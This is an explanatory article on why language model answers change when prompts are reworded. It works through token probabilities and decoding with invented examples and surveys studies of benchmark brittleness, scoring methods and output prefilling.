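# Sensitivity of language model answers to prompt phrasing and first-token choice

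## How does a language model turn a question into an answer?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train these models to predict text from the web, then train them further to follow instructions and answer questions.

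The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the user's question and any instructions, formatting and examples around it. A model can give different answers to two wordings of the same question. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the prompt is reworded without changing the question. A model also writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the first piece often determines the rest. Both effects result from a calculation that can be done by hand on a small example.

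### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. English tokens mostly match words, often with the preceding space attached, but text in other languages splits into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a 12-word German sentence that splits into 27 tokens. Every token has an index number, and the model receives only these numbers. Capitalising a word can change its tokens, so an edit that a reader would hardly notice may give the model a different input.

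Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the process with the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The chat software first adds a system prompt before the question. This is a standing instruction that the user does not see, such as to answer concisely. The software then splits the combined text into tokens and passes them through the network, which returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. "Charles" should rank high, and perhaps "The" as well, since it could begin a full sentence. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

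Because every token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule of probability. For an answer with tokens t₁, t₂, … tₙ:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, and "Darwin" a probability of 0.95 after "Charles". "Charles Darwin" then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, leaving aside the token that ends the response. Every factor is at most 1, so the product can never increase as an answer gets longer. Using a very simple model of requests to a restaurant guide, Jurafsky and Martin calculate a probability of 0.000031 for the ordinary sentence "I want English food". Comparing answers of different lengths by their raw probability therefore favours short ones.

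### One prediction step

Each factor in that product comes from a single pass through the network. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and transforms these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with the three-token prompt "refund order please", where attention at the last position gives a weight of 44 percent to "order", 31 percent to "refund" and 25 percent to "please". After the final layer, the vector at the last position is the context vector, the model's encoding of all the text so far.

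Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, which stays fixed after training, while the context vector changes with every prompt and every new token. Some papers call the context vector the "query" and the token vectors the "keys". To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product. The score, which researchers call a logit, is higher when the vectors align more closely. Hydari and Iqbal add a learned constant for each token to this score, but the formula in *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, omits the constant. According to the same chapter, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 16,384 numbers.

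Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token has a probability above zero, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Putting the softmax into the chain rule gives the probability of an answer as a product of softmax terms, one for each token, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows.

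This example works through the step with invented values, a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two numbers. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the tokens are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The first wording of the question produces the context vector (1.0, 0.9). "Canberra" has the token vector (2, 1), so its score is 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.9. The other two tokens score 2.8 and 1.4. The exponentials of the three scores are 18.17, 16.44 and 4.06, which add up to 38.67, so the probability of "Canberra" is 18.17 / 38.67 = 0.470.

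Now someone rewords the question, and the context vector moves slightly, to (0.9, 1.0).

| Token | Token vector | Score, first wording | Probability, first wording | Score, second wording | Probability, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (2, 1) | 2.9 | 0.470 | 2.8 | 0.423 |
| Sydney | (1, 2) | 2.8 | 0.425 | 2.9 | 0.467 |
| Melbourne | (0.5, 1) | 1.4 | 0.105 | 1.45 | 0.110 |

"Sydney" now ranks first, even though the token vectors have not changed and the two context vectors point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which equals 1 for identical directions, is 0.994. Real rewordings also seem to move the context vector only a little. In *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, Peng, An and Shang (2024) rephrased requests to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and found cosine similarities close to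 1.0 between the original and new context vectors.

A small shift can change the top token only if the top two tokens were nearly tied. If the first wording had produced the context vector (1.5, 0.5), "Canberra" would have had a probability of 0.68. The same shift, to (1.4, 0.6), would have lowered that to 0.64, and "Canberra" would still have been well ahead. The same rewording can therefore change the answer to one question but not another.

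### From probabilities to text

The network outputs probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. In the Australian example, it writes "Canberra" every time under the first wording and "Sydney" every time under the second, although the probability of "Canberra" fell by less than five percentage points. Under greedy decoding, a small change in the probabilities has no effect on the output unless it reverses the order of the top two tokens, in which case it produces a completely different answer.

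Greedy decoding can also miss a more probable sequence, because it compares only one token at a time. Suppose that "The" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token of the answer about Darwin, against 0.4 for "Charles", and that the most likely token after "The" has a probability of only 0.4, because so many sentences could follow. The most probable two-token opening that starts with "The" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, well below the 0.38 for "Charles Darwin", but greedy decoding still picks "The". This does little harm here, because the sentence may well go on to name Darwin, but it does more harm when the two most probable first tokens belong to different answers.

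Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which "The dog chased" is followed by "cat" with a probability of 0.66, "ball" with 0.24 and "car" with 0.10. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the most common method, because greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Researchers still often use greedy decoding when they want repeatable measurements.

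Most systems let the developer adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by this number before the softmax. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, the leading token has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1, and 0.45 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a wrong token that ranks first stays first at any temperature.

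Whichever method picks the token, ordinary decoding never goes back to replace it. The model computes every later probability with that token in the text. A model can write "Sydney" and then add that this was a mistake, but the word remains and still influences what follows. Some methods delay the choice. Beam search, which works well in machine translation, extends several unfinished answers and chooses among them later.

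### Where the answer begins

The first token a model writes may not be part of the answer. A chat model may open with a preamble such as "Great question!" or restate the question. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, a passage of intermediate steps that can run to thousands of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to do this by default. Hydari and Iqbal point out that models generate this passage in the same token-by-token loop as any other text, whether or not the user can see it.

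The first answer token is the token that begins the answer itself, after any preamble or reasoning. In "The author was Charles Darwin", it is "Charles", not "The". When the prompt makes the model answer immediately, the first answer token is also the first token the model writes. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used prompts of this type in *On the Tip of the Tongue* and found that the uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions is highest at the first answer token and drops sharply after it.

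After a long chain of thought, the context vector also encodes the reasoning. If that reasoning ends with "so the capital must be Canberra", the first answer token is almost determined, and the choice that decided the answer was probably made earlier, in the reasoning. Results about first answer tokens from models that reply at once therefore do not necessarily apply to models that reason first.

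### Where errors come from

An answer can go wrong at several points, and fixing one fault may not fix another. Rewording the question can move the context vector far enough to rank a different token first, as in the Australian example. Even without rewording, the ranking of first tokens can be skewed, because the token vectors are fixed and some tokens score high only because they resemble the leading ones. Peng and colleagues describe a case in which "P", the start of "Panda", raises the score of the unrelated letter "Q". Once a wrong first answer token is in the text, the model continues with text that fits it, even when it could have completed the right answer from the right first token.

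Some errors come from random variation, meaning differences between repeated attempts that follow no consistent direction. Sampling is the most obvious source, but greedy decoding does not remove the variation entirely. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a commercial service processes many users' requests in batches, and that batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. The scores then differ very slightly between runs, which is enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

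A systematic bias is an error that recurs in the same direction. With the invented numbers above, a user who samples a hundred answers to the first wording can expect about 47 to be "Canberra", 42 or 43 to be "Sydney" and 10 or 11 to be "Melbourne". Each answer is more likely to be wrong than right, but the correct answer is the most common one, and more samples make its lead easier to see. Under the second wording, "Sydney" leads by about 47 to 42, so more samples only make the wrong answer look better established.

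Whether an error is systematic depends on whether one repeats the same wording or varies it. The lead of "Sydney" is systematic across attempts with the second wording. Across many wordings, it may be an accident of one phrasing that the others cancel out, or it may appear in nearly all of them, in which case the cause is something more than the phrasing. Someone who has tried only one wording cannot tell which is true.

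All of this assumes a question with a single correct answer. A request such as "Show me some black and white animals" has many, so a model that names a panda on one attempt and a zebra on the next has made no error. Variation between attempts is useful here because it produces more of the valid answers. A bias is harmful because it makes the model repeat the same few animals and never name others it could.

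## How much do answers change when a question is reworded?

How much answers change depends on the kind of rewording, the model and the measure. Disrupting a question's spacing can lower accuracy more than completely paraphrasing it, and a model's average accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change.

### Early studies

Three studies from 2024 drew attention to the problem. Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points, as cited in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues paraphrased task instructions and argued for testing models with several prompts instead of one. Cao, Cai and colleagues had a language model paraphrase users' requests and recorded how well each model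 did under its least favourable wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that even strong models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families did much worse under that wording, which was often impossible to predict.

All three studies tested models that are now several generations old. The 76-point figure is also a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the effect on a typical task. Few researchers checked whether leading commercial models still had the problem, though many people assumed that larger and better-trained models would not.

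### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, checked this in *Brittlebench*, starting from eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In the other two, the model writes short computer programs (HumanEval) or solutions to arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

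The team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six models with downloadable weights: three Llama models from Meta and three Qwen 3 models from Alibaba. They made 15 kinds of change, in four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos, delete common words such as "of", merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
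- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question with the help of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One version changes the vocabulary, one changes the sentence structure, and one has no restrictions.

A change counts as a rewording only if the correct answer stays the same. To check this, the team had GPT-5 examine 2,400 questions with the four word-level changes most likely to alter the meaning. It found only five failures, such as a change that split the phrase "greater than". Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 percent of cases.

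The table gives results for four of the eight models. Each number is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change in the group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.49 | 9.42 |
| Padding | 1.87 | 0.77 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Augmentation | 1.56 | 4.75 | 1.88 | 14.78 |
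| Paraphrasing | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lowered accuracy for every model, including the largest. Extra spaces had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its accuracy from 78.64 to 72.15 percent, while typos lowered it by 4.28 points. For GPT-5, typos had the largest effect, lowering accuracy from 73.97 to 64.65 percent. These changes garbled the text badly. Under the default settings, each word had a 50 percent chance of getting typos, and each character had a 10 percent chance of being followed by up to ten extra spaces. A single mistyped word should therefore have a smaller effect.

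Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the average accuracy of most models, and the two Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on paraphrased questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may handle paraphrases well, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard language.

GPT-5 is the exception, with a drop of 5.66 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.69 to 12.35 points, because the result depends heavily on which benchmarks the average includes. GPT-5 also lost about four points when the prompt contained a persona or an emotional phrase, and 3.68 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation. Since such different changes lowered the score by similar amounts, paraphrasing itself is probably not the problem. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a common setting in large tests because it costs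 less, so the model may do better with its usual amount of reasoning.

Padding lowered accuracy the most for two of the open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text reduced accuracy from 43.48 to 21.87 percent for Llama and from 78.50 to 62.03 percent for Qwen. Changes can also add up. Applying two in a row to MMLU questions lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by as much as 45 points, and the result depended on which change came first.

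A change can alter the ranking of models because it affects some more than others. A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, counting even swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, better measures the size of the shift. It was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation but only 0.63 for line breaks around the text.

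On the two writing tasks, the team tested only Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Word-level changes reduced Qwen's success rate on HumanEval from 37.20 to 0.92 percent, mostly because the models copied the prompt's broken words into their programs, which then did not run. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen's accuracy from 65.05 to 20.47 percent, while augmentation raised Llama's from 53.75 to 65.58 percent.

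Reasoning before answering reduced the loss of accuracy only a little. Claude Opus 4.5 answered with and without a chain of thought under three word-level changes: typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Without a chain of thought, the changes lowered accuracy from 92.00 to 89.21 percent, a drop of 2.79 points. With one, accuracy fell from 93.02 to 90.64 percent, a drop of 2.38 points, which is about 15 percent smaller. The changes also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5. This comparison left out every question for which the software could not extract an answer from the output, which may be one reason these accuracies are so much higher than the 78.64 percent in the main results.

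### Separating wording from difficulty

A drop in average accuracy does not show how many individual answers changed. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other from changes in wording. Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, let D stand for the question and P for the wording of the prompt. Then:

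Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

E means an average and Var a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term is the variance across questions of each question's average result over all wordings. It is large when some questions are always easy for the model and others always hard. The second term is the variance between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. It is zero if rewording never changes whether an answer is right. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

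The following invented example has four questions, each asked in four wordings.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

Eight of the 16 answers are correct, so the overall mean is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The averages for the four questions are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their squared distances from 0.5 are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the difficulty term is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. The wording term is the average of the last column, which is also 0.125. Half of the variance is therefore due to wording, and the brittleness score is 0.5.

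Half of the questions flip between right and wrong depending on the wording, but accuracy is 50 percent under every wording because each one that leads to a right answer on question C leads to a wrong answer on question D. Comparing only the averages would therefore hide the effect of wording.

In the real data, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC most of the variance came from question difficulty.

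A high brittleness score doesn't necessarily mean that many answers flip. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly under every wording, and the other two correctly under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 99 percent and its total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The wording term is 2 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.005, about half of the total. This model gets almost the same score as the one in the table, although only 2 percent of its questions flip instead of 50 percent. The score also depends on the choice of changes, since harsher ones produce more flips, and it ignores rewordings that replace one wrong answer with another.

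The most important limitation is that the team ran each prompt only once, so random variation between runs looks like an effect of the wording. Suppose that in the example, the model answers questions C and D correctly half of the time at random, whatever the wording. A single run of each prompt could still produce the table above. The true wording term would be zero, and the 0.125 would come entirely from differences between runs. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their wording term as an upper limit. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which reduces the random variation but, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, does not always remove it on a commercial service.

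Running each prompt several times helps separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that studies with one sample per prompt may overestimate the effect of wording, and uses repeated samples to estimate the two sources of variation separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions about cultural values. It compares the spread of a model's answers over ten runs of one wording with the spread over 30 wordings at temperature zero. If the spread across wordings is no larger than the spread across runs, there is little reason to attribute the variation to wording.

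### Stable averages and unstable answers

The cancelling in the example also happens with real models. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B. The models had to write their own answers, unlike in the multiple-choice part of Brittlebench. The team used greedy decoding, so random variation should play only a small part. They discarded paraphrases that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that both versions meant exactly the same thing in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

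Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers changed far more often. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent with the original wording and 38.4 percent when each question was scored by its most common result across all wordings. But the result for the original wording differed from the most common one on 13.9 percent of the questions, and the wordings did not all give the same result on 29.7 percent.

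Some of these changes are less serious than they sound. On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a change. The small model Qwen 3 1.7B had inconsistent results on 47 percent of SimpleQA questions but answered only about 1 percent correctly, so most of its changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

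GPT-4.1 was more consistent on mathematics problems, where this complication does not arise, but it still got 15 percent of the GSM8K problems right under some wordings and wrong under others. Testing a model with one wording per question gives a fairly good estimate of its average accuracy, but does not show which of its correct answers would stay correct if the question were reworded.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Within the Qwen 3 family, a long chain of thought also improved consistency, but many answers still changed. Brittlebench compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a chain of thought on garbled text instead of paraphrases, so its finding does not contradict this one.

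### Decisions, labels and medical questions

Outside the standard benchmarks, some of the largest effects appear when a model has to apply a rule stated in the prompt. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, tested models that return a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text. In one task, the model gives a customer's support request a priority from 0 to 4. The rule is to start from the problem's urgency, then add one level if the customer is angry and one if they have an enterprise account.

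The most accurate of these models was Jev 1.13, a commercial product of TypeSafe AI. Its accuracy varied by 24 points between wordings of the same rule, none of them written to mislead. Accuracy in Kev, a family of open models, varied by 12 to 18 points. Every wording was tested on the same 500 requests, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the variation. These models do not write free text, so the variation also cannot come from mistakes in extracting answers from it, a possible source of apparent sensitivity in other studies.

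Researchers also use language models to label data, and the wording of the prompt can change a study's findings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares five wordings of one labelling prompt. Restructuring the clauses produced results that differed from those of the other wordings by 8 to 28 percentage points. Turning verbs into nouns shifted the results by 16.5 points from the original. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. These numbers measure changes in the labels, not in accuracy, so they do not show which wording was best.

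Models that grade the output of other models have a similar problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between the judges' verdicts under different paraphrases of the grading instructions. Small differences in meaning between the paraphrases may explain some of the disagreement. When human annotators rated whether pairs of instructions asked for the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100.

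The evidence is weaker for medical questions. Alkaeed tested older general models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and specialised medical ones on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The models mostly handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one example, about a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, breathlessness and a barrel-shaped chest, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original text but chose pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) when the sentence structure changed.

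Not all of Alkaeed's rewordings preserve the original meaning, though. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. A model that answers differently after such a change may be responding to the different meaning. The results are a reason to test current medical systems, but they do not show how sensitive those systems are.

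### Choices between values and open-ended writing

Some questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can only measure whether the model's choice changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models whether they would save an object about to be damaged before helping a person or animal in little danger. In one case, a dog stands in shallow water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. To test the effect of wording, the team had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase each of the 285 prompts once and kept the 262 paraphrases that passed two automatic checks.

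Rewording the question produced no reliable change in how often four 2026 models chose the living being. The rate fell by 3.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.1 for Kimi K3 and 5.6 for Jev 1.13, and rose by 2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash. All four changes are within the margin of error, but the margin for Jev is wide, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10.

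This result is compatible with the 24-point range that Sharma and colleagues found for the same version of Jev, because the two studies measured different things. Sharma and colleagues attached each restatement of the rule to every support request, so a confusing restatement lowered accuracy on the whole set. Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own paraphrase, so effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Individual choices may have flipped even though the overall rate stayed about the same.

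In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) tested open-ended writing by asking ten models, including some of the newest, to describe a creature from an alien planet. Three other models scored each description from 0 to 10 by counting the features that differ in kind from those of animals on Earth. For example, a creature gets a point for movement if it rolls, but not if it has six legs. The researchers wrote five alternative wordings of the basic prompt, "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail."

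| Model | Original wording | Lowest score under a rewording | Highest score under a rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 3.80 | 6.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 2.13 | 5.07 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 5.10 | 7.80 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 | 5.27 | 7.97 |

The models' scores typically differed by 1.21 points between two wordings. The models' rankings were similar but not the same, with a median correlation of 0.75. Only one of the 15 pairs of wordings met the researchers' standard for stability, which required similar rankings and similar scores.

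Each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording, at temperature 1, so random variation accounts for some of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain the largest ones. Claude Opus 5.5's scores under the original wording had a standard deviation of 1.50. If the spread was the same under the other wordings, the difference between an average of 30 descriptions and an average of ten has a standard error of about 0.55. The rise from 4.26 to 6.57 is more than four standard errors.

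That rise came from a wording that asked for a detailed description of "an organism" living on "a planet other than Earth". All ten models scored higher with this prompt than with the original, by an average of 2.38 points, whereas random variation would have raised some scores and lowered others. The scores may have risen because "organism" includes plants and microbes, while "creature" suggests an animal. If so, the models were responding to a change in the prompt's meaning.

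## How much of the measured change comes from the way answers are scored?

On multiple-choice tests, the scoring method can account for most of the measured change in accuracy. Two common shortcuts for automatic scoring often misidentify the model's answer. If a reworded prompt leads the model to phrase the same answer differently, these shortcuts can record a different answer. Scoring the full response removes most of the large changes in average accuracy, but many individual answers still change.

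### Two shortcuts and how they fail

The first shortcut, first-token scoring, works only for multiple-choice questions. The software gives the model a question with options labelled A to D, runs the network once and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. It also suited older models, which could continue a text but were poor at following instructions. A chat model often starts its reply with "Sure" or "The", so the first token it writes is not the answer letter.

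Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are A (Sydney), B (Melbourne), C (Canberra) and D (Perth). The table gives invented probabilities for the first token under two wordings. The second wording adds "Reply with one letter".

| First token | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.900 | 0.020 |
| The | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| A | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.030 |
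| C | 0.010 | 0.830 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.020 |

Under the first wording, the model writes "Sure! The capital of Australia is Canberra, so the answer is C." First-token scoring ignores "Sure" and "The", which together have 97 percent of the probability, and compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. "A" is slightly more probable than the other three, so the software marks a correct answer wrong. Under the second wording, the model writes "C" and the software marks it right. The score changes even though the model chose Canberra both times.

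The second shortcut is to let the model write its answer and then search the text for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. The sentence "The answer is C" does not fit that pattern, so it counts as wrong even if C is correct. A looser pattern that accepts the first capital letter from A to D would extract C from that sentence, but it would extract A from "A common guess is Sydney, but the answer is C".

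Small differences in layout can cause such errors. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, compares pattern matching with human marking on MMLU questions. Qwen 3 32B scored 79 percent under pattern matching and 85 percent under human marking, because the patterns missed some answers in bold, italics or boxes. Gemma 3 27B scored 80 percent under both methods, so the choice of method changed which model ranked higher.

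### How often the letter and the text disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often first-token scoring picks a different option from the one in the model's written answer. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten orders. To identify the option chosen in each written answer, they trained a separate model on responses that people had labelled. It was correct 99 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for simple text matching.

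On the survey questions, the two methods disagreed in 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3 percent for the largest (70 billion). Many of the smallest model's mismatches came from refusals to give an opinion, but a considerable share did not. Telling the models to start their answers with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not eliminate it.

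On MMLU, first-token and text scoring disagreed on 51.4 percent of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, but its accuracy differed by only about six points, from 34.9 percent with first tokens to 41.0 percent with the text. Many of the disagreements therefore cancelled out or were between two wrong answers. For the three Mistral models, the methods disagreed on between 9 and 15 percent of questions, and accuracy differed by less than one point.

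A change in the prompt can affect the score more than the written answer. When the instructions included a sample that ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave C as the answer about 85 percent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model. When the instructions had no sample and told the model to begin with a single letter, the figure was 32.1 percent. With the sample, the model's written answers were spread much more evenly across the options than its first-token choices, so the sample mainly changed the probability of "C" as the first token.

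If first-token scores exaggerate prompt sensitivity, written answers should change less under the same rewordings. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped words or reordered the options, and measured the spread of each model's answers as entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 when it splits evenly between two.

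| Model | Mismatch between letter and text | Entropy with words swapped (first token / text) | Entropy with options reordered (first token / text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.55 / 0.32 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.53 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly more stable than first-token scores for the three models with a high mismatch between the two. For Mistral 7B, which usually starts with the letter as instructed, the two methods gave nearly the same result. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, written answers also showed less preference for particular option letters than first-token scores, even after a statistical correction for that preference. Scoring written answers reduced the measured sensitivity but did not remove it, since their entropy was still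 well above zero for every model.

These models are old, but scoring still causes large errors with newer ones. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, they scored the same set of responses from Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, in two ways. The model got 0.3 percent when the whole response had to match the correct answer and 80.0 percent when only the beginning had to match.

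Neither shortcut was consistently better. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 scored 86.6 percent when the software compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7 percent when it extracted answers from the text with a pattern. Qwen 3.6 scored 59.2 percent from probabilities and 85.9 percent from text. Qwen 3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may be why it scored lower when its probabilities were read immediately.

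Such large gaps are unusual. Among the affected models, the median difference was 2.8 percentage points between scoring by probabilities and scoring by text, and 1.3 points between different ways of extracting an answer from the text. The scoring method matters little for a typical model, but a few models whose answers are badly misread can distort a ranking or an estimate of prompt sensitivity.

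### Starting the answer for the model

Output prefilling makes first-token scoring more reliable. The software writes the start of the model's response, such as "The correct option is:", and then compares the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token. The model continues from this text as it would from its own output, so the scored token is much more likely to be the start of the answer than an opening word.

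*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested prefilling on eight open models and 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose for every model, from a gain of 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. Without prefilling, Gemma 2 began every response with "The", so its most probable first token was never an option letter. With prefilling, that token was an option letter on 99.2 percent of MMLU questions, and accuracy rose from 33.9 to 72.1 percent. The model itself was unchanged, so the earlier score had greatly understated what it could do.

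For Gemma 2, an instruction to answer only with one of the options worked almost as well as prefilling, raising its MMLU score to 70.2 percent. For other models, the instruction was less reliable and sometimes lowered accuracy. Mistral Nemo 12B's MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 58.1 percent with the instruction but rose slightly, to 66.0 percent, with prefilling.

Even with prefilling, models do not always answer with a letter. On MMLU, the share of cases in which Phi-4's most probable next token was a valid option rose from 10.7 percent to only 41.2 percent. Some scores also fell with prefilling. Gemma 7B's accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices, dropped from 77.5 to 64.3 percent.

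The wording of the inserted phrase can also affect the result. Cappelletti and colleagues tried ten versions. On MMLU, the standard deviation in accuracy was below one percentage point for every model, but for Gemma 7B on Moral Stories it was about seven points.

Prefilling also makes the model answer without reasoning first. On benchmarks that need multi-step reasoning, such as MathQA, models sometimes did better when they could write freely. Prefilling is therefore a good way to measure a model's immediate choice among fixed options, but that choice may differ from the answer a user would see after the model reasons.

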